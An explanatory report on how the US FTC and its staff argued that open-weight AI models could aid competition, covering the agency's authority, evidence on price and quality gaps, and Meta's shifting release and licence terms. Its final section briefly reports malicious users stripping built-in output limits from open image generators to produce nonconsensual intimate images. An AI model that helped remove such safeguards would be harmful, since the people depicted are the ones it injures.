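# The US Federal Trade Commission on open-weight AI models and competition

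## What has the FTC said about open-weight models, and with what authority?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a US agency that enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. Between June 2023 and January 2025, then-chair Lina Khan and agency staff argued that AI models which anyone can download could help smaller firms compete with the largest technology companies. But they thought these models would have to come close to the best private ones in quality, and that the companies releasing them could undo the benefit by imposing restrictive licences or closing access once users depended on them. The argument appears in two staff blog posts, a speech by Khan and a staff report. None of the four is a rule or an enforcement decision, and the FTC has since removed one of the posts from its website.

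### The agency and its powers

The FTC has seats for five commissioners, one of whom serves as chair. The commissioners vote on formal acts such as suing a company or issuing a rule. The staff who work under them include lawyers, economists and, in the Office of Technology launched in 2023, people who have built software. Staff can study a market and publish their views, but they cannot bind the Commission.

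Most of the FTC's power over companies comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act. Its competition provision bans "unfair methods of competition", a phrase Congress left undefined. The ban covers what the main antitrust statutes forbid, and the FTC has long held, with some support from the courts, that it covers other conduct too. In a June 2023 post on competition in generative AI, FTC staff gave examples of conduct that might qualify. A company might tie two products together, refusing to sell one unless the customer also buys the other. A company that rents out computing and also sells AI might give its own AI business better terms than it gives rival developers. How broadly the FTC interprets the phrase depends partly on who leads the agency. In June 2026, after a change of leadership, the law firm Proskauer described a "more restrained conception of FTC authority".

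Section 5 also bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices, and most of the agency's consumer protection work rests on that ban. Jung (2024), in *Comments of Andy Jung at the FTC Open Commission Meeting*, summarised the tests on behalf of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh that injury. Jung thought these powers were a better answer to scams run on open models than the new law then before California's legislature. The unfairness test also makes competition relevant to consumer protection cases, because if releasing a model's weights helps competition, that benefit counts against a finding that the release was unfair.

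The FTC can gather information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Section 6(b) of the Act lets the Commission order a company to answer written questions about its business, conduct, management and relations with other companies, according to the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Section 6(f) lets the agency publish parts of the answers where that serves the public interest. In an earlier 6(b) study, published in 2021, the FTC counted 616 acquisitions by five large technology companies that were outside the normal merger notification system. In January 2024 the Commission voted to study partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, which rent out computing. It sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, which supplied information until September 2024. That study led to the staff report of January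 2025.

### Weights, training and access

A generative AI model produces text, images or other content. Its output depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers its developer sets by training it.

Training usually happens in stages, and the first, pre-training, costs the most. The developer runs an enormous collection of examples through the model until it becomes broadly competent in a domain such as language or images. A language model at this stage can continue a sentence. In their 2023 post, FTC staff gave the example of a sentence about a family taking its pet goat somewhere, which the model might complete with "park", "vet" or "farm". Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. FTC staff put that at roughly 112 million novels. The computing is also expensive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic,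 said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and he expected the figure to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A large model that others can adapt to many uses is called a foundation model.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a pre-trained model to a task, such as answering questions in a chat. It takes far less data and computing than pre-training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, so a developer can fine-tune a model on consumer-grade graphics chips. FTC staff wrote in 2023 that a company without a pre-trained model to fine-tune must find a partner that owns one, pay to build its own, or use one that is publicly available.

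The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private. Customers can reach the model only through the owner's products, often an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model on the owner's servers. The owner sets the price and terms and can change both. Someone who has downloaded the weights of an open-weight model can run it on their own machines or on machines rented from any cloud provider willing to host it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, said that this lets a hospital or a bank use the model without sharing its data with the developer, but makes the developer less able to monitor use and misuse.

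In January 2025 the flagship models of all five companies in the partnership study were closed.

### "Open-weights" and "open source"

In the January 2025 report, FTC staff defined "open-weights models" as generative AI models whose weights the public can download for free, along with the code to run them. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, six months earlier, Khan (2024) had defined them as models whose weights are publicly available. Neither definition covers what people may lawfully do with a model they download. A model with a restrictive licence therefore still counts as open-weight, and a startup cannot tell from the label alone whether it may build a competing product. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reserves the term for models that people can also freely modify and fine-tune.

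In June 2023, FTC staff consistently wrote of "open-source" models, but by July 2024 the Office of Technology had switched to "open-weights". Khan explained the change to an audience of startup founders by saying that the software definition of "open source" "does not translate neatly to AI". In software, the term has a settled meaning. Programmers publish the source code, the instructions that people write and read, under a licence that lets anyone inspect, change and rebuild the program. A model's weights are the product of training and do not come with the data or the process that produced them, so a developer who has only the weights can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it.

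When the July 2024 post appeared, people in the field were still arguing over what "open source" should require of an AI model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, finished its definition for AI only later that year. As the news site Forkast summarises it, the definition requires developers to release the weights, the original training code, and enough information about the training data for others to reproduce the model. Developers often describe a release as open when they have shared only the weights, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

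In the January 2025 report, FTC staff treated openness as a spectrum, with releasing the weights as the minimum. A developer can also publish its training code, and either describe the data it used for training and fine-tuning or release it in full. Separately, the licence may or may not restrict how people use, modify and redistribute the model. Outsiders can therefore do much more with some downloadable models than with others. Researchers who have the training code and data can check how the developer built the model and try to reproduce it. A company can sell a product based on a permissively licensed model without having the data, but it has to rely on the developer's account of what went into the model. In a footnote, staff suggested that models that are neither fully open nor fully closed might be called "clopen", a mathematical term for sets that are both open and closed.

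Like FTC staff, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) distrust a simple division between "open" and "closed", calling the choice a dangerous oversimplification that the AI debate took from open-source software. The comparison with software remains popular. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from July, begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s. The FTC addresses the objection in its definitions by treating openness as a spectrum. Its evidence is more vulnerable to the objection, because both the July 2024 post and Khan's speech used the history of open-source software to predict the effects of open weights. Khan's example was the operating system Linux.

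### The four documents and their legal weight

| Date | Document | Author | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | FTC post on generative AI and competition | Staff of the Bureau of Competition and the Office of Technology | Staff commentary |
| 10 July 2024 | *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, a post | Staff of the Office of Technology | Staff commentary; no longer on the FTC's site |
| 25 July 2024 | Speech at Y Combinator, a startup accelerator in San Francisco | Khan | Statement by the chair |
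| 17 January 2025 | FTC report on AI partnerships | Staff of the Office of Technology | Staff report, which the Commission voted to release |

The January 2025 report comes closest to an act of the Commission, but it is only a staff report. According to the FTC press release, the commissioners voted 5-0 "to allow staff to issue the report". Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, likewise described a vote "to release a staff report". He and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented in part. The title page carries a notice that the views are those of the authors and not necessarily those of the Commission or any commissioner, and that the report does not assess whether anyone broke the law. Staff added that they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis.

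Open weights were also a side issue in that report. They take up two paragraphs in a background chapter on how AI products are built, and the longest quotation in those paragraphs comes from the July 2024 post. The unanimous vote gives the argument for open weights very little support, because the commissioners were voting to let staff publish a study of partnerships, in which staff repeated their own earlier definition.

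Khan's speech has a different standing. She spoke in the agency's name at several points, as when she told the founders that "the FTC uses the phrase" open-weights models. Founders and their lawyers had reason to listen, because a chair directs the staff and has a large say in what they investigate. But a chair has one of the commission's five votes and cannot make law in a speech.

These documents set no rules that a company could violate. To act against a developer that, for example, opened a model to attract users and then closed it to shut out rivals, the FTC would have to bring a case under Section 5 and prove that the conduct was an unfair method of competition. The documents show what the agency's staff and chair were watching for at the time, but they do not determine how a court or a later Commission would judge the conduct.

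### The removal of the July 2024 post

The FTC took down *On Open-Weights Foundation Models* "sometime in September" 2025, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*, which relied on WIRED's reporting. In August, the agency had removed two other AI posts from Lina Khan's time as chair, both about harm to consumers. In March, it had deleted more than 300 posts, most from the same period.

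The FTC gave no public reason for deleting the posts. When Gizmodo asked for one, it received an automatic reply about the government shutdown. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*, which also draws on WIRED, reports that under President Biden the agency's leaders instead put warning labels on older guidance they disagreed with. An unnamed FTC source told WIRED that removing the posts raised "serious compliance concerns" under two federal laws on government records and data.

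There is little evidence that the FTC removed the July 2024 post because it rejects open weights. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages developers to release open models, which is why Gizmodo found the deletion odd. The agency also left up some of what Khan's staff had written on AI and competition. The June 2023 post, which lists many ways large technology companies might suppress rivals, was still on the site in April 2026, and a January 2025 post by the Office of Technology on the partnership study was there in July 2026. The site also hosts the text of Khan's speech and the staff report. The July 2024 post was not binding, so removing it changed no company's legal obligations.

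Parts of the missing text are quoted elsewhere. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* quotes a sentence in which staff treated the history of open-source software as "a vision of the value that could result" from open weights. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, quoted the conclusion that such models could "drive innovation, reduce costs, increase consumer choice" and benefit the public generally. Jung quoted a passage in which staff saw privacy and security gains in models that run on a consumer's own device, and another on the "spam, scams, and other harmful uses" that cheap access makes easier. Khan's speech, given fifteen days after the post appeared, covers much of the same ground and is available in full, so it is the best single source for the argument the agency's leadership made in the summer of 2024.

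## Why did the FTC expect open-weight models to increase competition?

FTC staff and Khan expected open-weight models to help smaller firms because these firms could download a base model instead of paying to pre-train one. They could spend their money on adapting the model and building a product, and they would have an alternative if the owner of a closed model raised prices. For this to work, open models must come close to closed ones in quality, and smaller firms must be able to afford the computing power to run them. In late 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best closed one, and open models usually cost far less per token.

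### Control over data, talent and compute

In the June 2023 post, FTC staff wrote that a company needs data, skilled people and compute (chips and computing time) to build a generative model. They warned that if a few firms control any of these, those firms may be able to hold back their rivals, and could influence much of the economy if AI becomes an essential tool.

Staff thought established companies had an advantage in data, engineers and compute. Those companies have collected data from their own users for years, while a newcomer in a field such as healthcare or finance may struggle to get it. Engineers who can build these models are rare, and staff worried that powerful employers would lock them in with non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival. New firms usually rent their compute, which only a handful of cloud providers offer. Because pre-training needs so much of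 all three, staff thought a small number of incumbents could own all the best base models.

### Why a public base model makes entry cheaper

The staff's example of cheap fine-tuning was LoRA, which saves money by training far fewer numbers. A model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the adapted model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the developer trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

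A firm that wants to build a specialised AI product needs the weights of a base model, which is why FTC staff cared whether good base models were public. A public model removes the largest cost of entry, but the firm still has to find data for its field, hire people who can deploy the model, and pay for the computing to run it.

Staff supported the argument with the recent history of image generation. In 2022, open models with similar abilities appeared after closed image generators made major advances. Outside developers produced many versions of the open models, and according to staff, these soon overtook the closed ones that had inspired them. Nearly anyone could now adapt and run an image model with a small dataset and cheap hardware. Staff concluded that open source might have the same effect on generative AI more widely, "if it can reach parity with the quality of proprietary models".

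This is only one example, and staff gave no measurements of quality or market share. It is evidence that outsiders can quickly improve a model once they have it, but weaker evidence that anyone will keep paying to pre-train and give away large language models, which cost far more to build.

### What staff and Khan added in 2024

Besides its general claims about innovation, cost and choice, the July 2024 post favoured models that run on a consumer's own device. Staff gave privacy, security and easier auditing as reasons, according to Jung. Such models also matter for competition, because a company whose product runs on its customers' laptops does not need an API or a cloud provider for that product. However, models small enough for modest hardware are less capable. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, compared models on an index of general capability in its September 2026 report, *The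 state of open source AI*. The best open model trailed the closed leader by three points, while the best model that could run on a single graphics chip trailed it by 23.

Two weeks after the post, Khan explained at Y Combinator how startups would gain. Developers who do not have to train a model can put their capital into products and services. Venture capitalists can fund new uses of AI without first paying each startup to build a model. And a startup that uses an open model is "less likely to have the ground shift under them" from a sudden, steep increase in what a model's owner charges for API access.

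The worry about sudden price rises came from Khan's wider criticism of large technology platforms. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), a February speech to founders and investors in Washington, she complained that startups were subject to "the arbitrary whims of the existing giants". Her main example was the app store, whose owner can charge high fees, favour its own products or remove a developer without notice. In July she repeated the phrase almost word for word about closed AI developers and cloud providers.

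Khan did not mention open weights in the February speech, but two of its points apply to them. She praised a 1956 settlement that made AT&T license its existing patents without royalties, after which young and small companies built on its inventions. Open weights similarly give small firms free use of something expensive to create, although developers release them voluntarily. She also said startups feared that using AI models might pass commercially sensitive data to the large AI firms. A startup can avoid that problem by running an open model on its own machines.

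### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a startup sends 10 billion tokens a month through a closed model's API. At $2 per million tokens, its monthly bill is $20,000. If the model's owner then raises the price to $6, the bill becomes $60,000. The startup could instead rent machines and run an open-weight model for $30,000 a month, or $3 per million tokens.

At the original API price, the open model would have cost the startup $10,000 more. It becomes the better deal once the API price passes $3. An API owner who knows this has a reason not to charge much more than $3, so the startup can benefit from the open model without running it. Open models may therefore hold prices down even when few companies use them.

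In practice, the API owner can charge more than $3. Suppose the startup would have to spend $90,000 on rewriting and retesting its product to switch models. Spread over a year, that adds $7,500 a month to the cost of the open model, so the owner can charge up to $3.75 before the startup gains by leaving. If the open model also makes more mistakes, and correcting them takes $20,000 of staff time each month, the limit rises to $5.75. If the rent for the machines also doubles to $60,000, the startup would gain nothing by leaving, even at the $6 price.

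### NTIA's doubts

NTIA published an assessment of open weights in July 2024 and was more doubtful than the FTC. It thought they were unlikely to have much effect on the market for the most advanced models, because few organisations have the compute and other resources to build one. But it expected more competition among the applications that companies build on top of models, even if only a few base models exist.

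NTIA compared AI models to books and television shows, which are expensive to produce and cheap to copy. In such markets, successful companies can spend more on quality and drive out competitors. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI around $100 million. Meta was expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, compared with the $2.6 billion over six years then proposed for a national computing programme for researchers.

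NTIA warned that releasing model weights could create "the perception of more competition", with many companies selling AI products while a few still controlled most of the compute and skilled staff. Cloud providers can also profit from open models they did not make. NTIA cited a 2023 statement from Microsoft that offering customers a choice of models would strengthen its position as a cloud platform. In its 2026 industry letter, Microsoft argued that open weights increase competition in chips, cloud computing and applications as well as among model developers. That may be right, but Microsoft also earns money when customers rent its machines to run open models.

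NTIA raised another possible cost: if customers choose free models, closed developers earn less and may invest less in expensive research.

FTC staff would have agreed with much of this, since their argument began with the concentration of compute. Khan made the broader claim that open weights had "tremendous potential" to promote competition "across the AI stack", meaning at every level from chips to applications. NTIA's account is more convincing about chips and cloud computing, where a startup that downloads a model still buys from the same few suppliers. Its doubts about the market for advanced models look weaker now that open models are so close behind the best closed ones.

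### The quality gap in late 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models were behind closed ones. He took each open model's score on an index of general capability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model from a US company, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a business that will not use Chinese models faces a gap of about six months.

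The gap has not closed steadily since the FTC made its argument. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released two days before Khan's speech at Y Combinator, was 71 days behind at launch by Raschka's measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. Several major releases in between were further behind.

Other measurements put the gap a little larger, and it varies by task. The research group Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by four months on average since January 2026. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for a test of visual and spatial reasoning. Mozilla reported that Kimi K3 had led a ranking for building websites, but that Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of it on professional knowledge work, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

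Open models have not matched the most capable closed models, but a customer may not need the most capable model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argued in August that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They thought this was new, writing that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model for economically valuable work when it was released in January 2025. A startup now has a real alternative to the closed API if its product works well with a model from a few months ago, but not if it competes on having the most capable model available.

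### Prices

The fullest study of the market is Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). They matched benchmark scores with daily records for May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. They estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. Weighted by use, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, 87% less than the $1.86 for closed models. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on a test of graduate-level science questions.

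Nagle and Yue attributed most of the price difference to competition among hosts. Sixteen companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, although the correlation was modest (−0.23).

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar figure in data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, where open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same capability. They also found that open models had driven the growth in the number of developers and hosts, as the FTC had hoped.

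However, hosts of the same model are not perfect substitutes. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that they can differ enough in quality, speed and reliability to make the cheapest one a poor choice. A startup that switches hosts therefore still has to test the new one.

It is harder to tell whether open models force closed developers to cut prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports price cuts at closed competitors after each major open release. It also finds that concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The paper concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent. But prices were falling throughout the period, by a factor of 600 in the paper's data, so some cuts would have followed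 an open release by coincidence. And 2,086 is still above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines.

Economic theory suggests that the pressure is uneven. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a market in which customers who place a low value on AI move to the cheap open model, while those who value it most stay with the premium one. The closed developer cuts prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave. The startups Khan discussed would be protected if they were in that middle group, but much less so if they depended on the best model.

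Closed developers have also become more competitive on price. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), a company analysis from October, identified the most capable model available at each cost per task. An open model was the best choice at 41% of budgets in June 2026, but at 3% by the end of October. Cost per task is a better guide for buyers than price per token, because a model with cheap tokens can use many more of them to do the same job. The result may be a sign of competition working, if closed developers cut prices in response to open rivals, but it also means that open models were then a weaker threat at most budgets. The 3% figure does not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a few days later.

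### Who uses open models

In Nagle and Yue's data from 2025, open models handled about 20% of tokens and earned about 4% of revenue. Quality alone doesn't explain the low use, because among models with similar prices and benchmark scores, open ones were used 63% to 88% less. Nagle and Yue calculated that if customers switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks, average prices would fall by about 70%. They scaled this up to savings of $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025.

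That figure is a rough upper estimate of what customers were missing. It assumes that OpenRouter's customers are typical and leaves out the cost of switching and everything that benchmarks do not measure. Nagle, who is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, told Eastwood that companies build "a whole ecosystem" around a closed model and that leaving it is expensive at first (*AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*). Reliability, security and regulation are other reasons to stay.

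Nagle and Yue also estimated that existing users of open models would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year if those models disappeared, a small sum by comparison. But they assumed closed models' prices would stay the same. If open models keep those prices down, as in the worked example, the real benefit is larger and also reaches customers who never use an open model.

An open model can restrain prices only if customers are willing to switch, and the evidence on whether they are is mixed. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But this compares different models, and better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which hides the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when prices fall, use rises by a slightly larger percentage in the short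 run, but they called the estimate preliminary. They also found that most firms still did most of their work with a single model.

Use of open models on OpenRouter has grown sharply since then. By the summer of 2026, the investor Tunguz put their share of tokens at 69%. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models there in August were open, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites evidence that US firms are moving work to Chinese models to save money. OpenRouter's customers can change models unusually easily, so the share elsewhere is probably lower. Token share is also a poor measure of revenue. *State of AI* found that open models did large volumes of low-value work, while closed models were still used for the more valuable tasks.

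Developers often try open models without building products on them. In a May 2026 survey by SlashData, a research firm, and Mozilla, 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% of those using open models had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. According to Mozilla's report, the difficulty they mentioned most often was the cost of infrastructure or compute (27%), and only 17% said the models were not good enough.

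## What did the FTC say could stop open-weight models from helping competition?

In her July 2024 speech at Y Combinator, Khan warned that the owner of an open model might close it once users depended on it, that the licence might stop users from competing, and that criminals would use the model too. Closing a model is less dangerous than her comparison with Facebook implies, because nobody can switch off weights that a startup has already downloaded. But the owner can keep its next model closed or release it on stricter terms. Meta, long the leading US publisher of open weights, did both in 2026.

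### Open first, closed later

In a June 2023 post, FTC staff used the phrase "open first, closed later" to describe firms that use open source to attract business, gather a steady stream of data and gain the advantages of scale. Such a firm can later close off its products, which locks customers in and keeps competitors out. Staff wrote that experience had shown this, but gave no example.

The strategy works only if a product gets better or harder to leave as it grows. FTC staff thought both could happen in generative AI. A model that has served more users for longer may give better answers, which attracts more users, and companies that build on one supplier's platform may come to depend on it. A rival that arrives after the closure has to match a product improved by years of user data and persuade customers to leave a platform they depend on.

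Khan told the founders that "it matters who develops and owns the open model". Her examples came from cases against Meta and Google, though she didn't say which owners worried her. Meta had let outside developers build apps that worked with Facebook, and later restricted access for those that challenged it. She said the Justice Department was alleging "a version of this story" in its lawsuits against Google.

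The Facebook apps relied on APIs. Vine, a video app owned by Twitter, used one to help its users find their Facebook friends until Facebook cut off Vine's access in 2013.

### What the courts decided about Meta

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 over its treatment of developers and over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The court dealt with these claims separately, and the FTC has so far lost on both.

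The court had rejected the FTC's claims about developers before trial, more than two years before Khan used them as an example. In June 2021 Judge James Boasberg held that antitrust law generally allowed Facebook to refuse its rivals access. Cutting off a particular app that already had access might be unlawful, but the FTC's examples dated from 2013, which he thought too long ago to justify an injunction. In January 2022 he let a revised complaint about the acquisitions go ahead, but not the claims about the developer rules, because Facebook had dropped those rules in 2018.

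After a six-week trial over the acquisitions, Boasberg found on 18 November 2025 that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly in personal social networking, whether or not it had one when it bought the two companies. He saw ample evidence that Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Meta Victory in FTC Case*. He wrote that apps rose and fell so quickly that the FTC had "understandably struggled to fix the boundaries of Meta's product market", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* (2025). In January 2026 the FTC filed a notice of appeal and again accused Meta of keeping a monopoly by buying competitors.

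The two rulings show that a case against a company for opening a product and then closing it would be hard to win, though neither makes the practice lawful in every case. The harm from closure may appear years after the company opened its product, when the conduct may be too old to challenge or the market may have changed. That would be a particular problem in AI, where the leading model can change within months. The FTC could try to rely on the broader reach of Section 5 instead, but it would have to persuade a court to accept that.

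### Why downloaded weights are different

Vine lost its friend-finding feature because the feature depended on Facebook's servers, but a downloaded model keeps working as before after the developer changes its policy.

The startup's legal right to use the model can also outlast a change in the developer's policy. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a royalty-free right to use, modify and redistribute the model. Meta can end the licence if the user breaches any of its terms, and the user must then delete the model. The licence also ends if the user sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes the user's intellectual property. But no clause lets Meta end the licence simply because it decides to stop giving models away.

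Meta has already stopped offering one popular model, Llama 3.1 70B, on its download page. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* recommends Llama 3.3 70B as a replacement. Companies that have a copy of the older model can keep using it.

Downloads also bring the developer less data than Khan's account suggests. Meta says it cannot see what people type into a downloaded Llama model, or what the model produces, unless they publish it or send it to Meta. It does collect such data through its API. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* describes a version of that API that costs much less because Meta may train on customers' inputs and outputs. Open weights can still bring in users who later move to the API, but the downloads don't produce the stream of data that FTC staff had in mind.

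The comparison with Facebook is weakest on network effects. A developer cut off from Facebook could not find another network with the same people on it, but a startup can replace a language model with any other that meets its needs, because a model is just as useful to the startup if no one else uses it.

Closure still hurts the startup, because it gets no more improvements or safety fixes and its model falls further behind each new release. If it switches to a different model, it has to repeat any fine-tuning, because LoRA adjustments trained for one model do not carry over to another. The developer can also attach a new licence to any later version it releases. The old weights give the startup time to find an alternative, which an API customer might not have, but a good alternative may not exist.

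### Meta's release policy in 2026

Meta began releasing its Llama models in February 2023 and became the best-known example of a large US company giving away model weights. In April 2026 it launched a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights. At first Meta offered it only in its own products and to selected partners through an API. Fortune (2026) called this "even more proprietary" than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

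In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a 6,500-word essay the same day, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

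When Meta kept that promise, it already had better models. It launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would open that version, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 October it introduced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept their weights private. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the model promised in August.

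Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Its policy is therefore to sell access to its best model and give away an older one. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, contrasts Wang's explanation with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Wang still wants Meta to offer high-quality open models, and expects open models to dominate the industry.

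Meta's conduct partly resembles what the FTC described, since it attracted developers with open models and then kept its best work closed. But the FTC was concerned about companies that close their models after becoming dominant, and Meta never became dominant with Llama. As Nolan notes, its rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. The change may have had more to do with recovering the cost of training, or with the security concerns Wang mentioned, than with locking in developers.

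Developers could also turn to Chinese open models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated in October that without Muse Spark Open and another new US model, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. A startup willing to use a Chinese model therefore lost little when Meta held back its weights, but other startups had much weaker options for most of the year. Chinese competition may even have helped lead Meta to release weights again, since Zuckerberg presented the August releases as an American answer to Chinese open models.

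### How a licence can limit a competitor

Khan warned that a developer could publish a model's weights under licence terms that "ultimately restrict developers from using it to meaningfully compete". She did not name a licence in the speech or give an example of such a term.

Llama's licences include an example of such terms. Since Llama 2, Meta has required any company with more than 700 million monthly users, including users of affiliated companies, to ask for permission to use the models, which Meta can refuse for any reason. Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough*, noted that Snapchat had 750 million monthly users and that TikTok was expected to reach 834 million that year. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told her the clause seemed designed to keep large competitors from benefiting.

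This threshold is little threat to small companies. Meta counts users in the month before it releases each version, so a startup that later passes 700 million keeps its rights to the versions it already has and needs permission only for new ones. The companies that the clause excludes can usually afford to train their own models. Another analyst told Robison that by giving away a capable model, Meta made it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. A licence can therefore exclude a few large rivals and still increase competition overall.

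Meta's early rules on outputs were a bigger obstacle to new model developers. A small developer can improve its own model cheaply by training it on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In the Llama 2 licence, Meta (2023) banned the use of Llama or anything it produced "to improve any other large language model". A startup could build a chatbot on Llama 2 but not use its answers to train a competing model. The same restriction applied to Llama 3.

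Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1, two days before Khan's speech. The newer licences let developers train other models, including rivals, on Llama's outputs, but the name of any such model they distribute must begin with "Llama". Products built on Llama must also display the words "Built with Llama".

Some restrictions depend on where a company is based. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) does not grant people and businesses based in the European Union the right to use Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. But Meta says a company based elsewhere may build a product on such models and sell it in the EU. A French startup could therefore face an American competitor in France whose product uses a model the startup has no right to build on.

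Muse Spark Open has a new licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says its "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. According to Lambert, a company that builds on the model needs a separate agreement with Meta if its whole business makes more than $20 million a month. He reports that the terms also cover the model's outputs and anything derived from it, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train models on those outputs. Companies may use the model for internal research and applications.

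A limit of $20 million a month affects far more companies than one of 700 million users. It applies to a startup just as the startup becomes large enough to challenge an established company, which is closer to what Khan warned about than anything in the Llama licences. The purpose is probably to make money. Lambert notes that other developers of open models have set similar thresholds so they can claim a share of the revenue when a hosting company sells access to the model. Taking this share may hurt competition among hosts, but it also gives developers a reason to keep releasing weights.

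It is hard to say how much these terms matter in practice. Lambert writes that almost nobody complies with the rules on displaying a model's name, that no court has tested the new licence, and that Meta will probably pursue only egregious violations. He thinks licences have not so far decided which models people adopt. But a startup that hopes to attract investors or a buyer can't rely on Meta's tolerance, because the investors' or buyer's lawyers will read the licence.

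Developers can avoid these problems by choosing a model with a standard permissive licence. Meta released Muse Glimmer under one, Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification and sets no limit on users or revenue. But a startup that wants Meta's more capable open model, Muse Spark Open, has to accept stricter terms. That model has 816 billion parameters, compared with Glimmer's 30 billion.

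### Misuse

FTC staff first gave an example of misuse in the June 2023 post, writing that developers had released open image generators with built-in limits on their output, and that malicious users had removed the limits and made intimate images of people without their consent. A year later, Khan told the founders that criminals could use AI to clone voices and defraud consumers, and to create sexually explicit images of people, including children, without consent. She said this was already happening.

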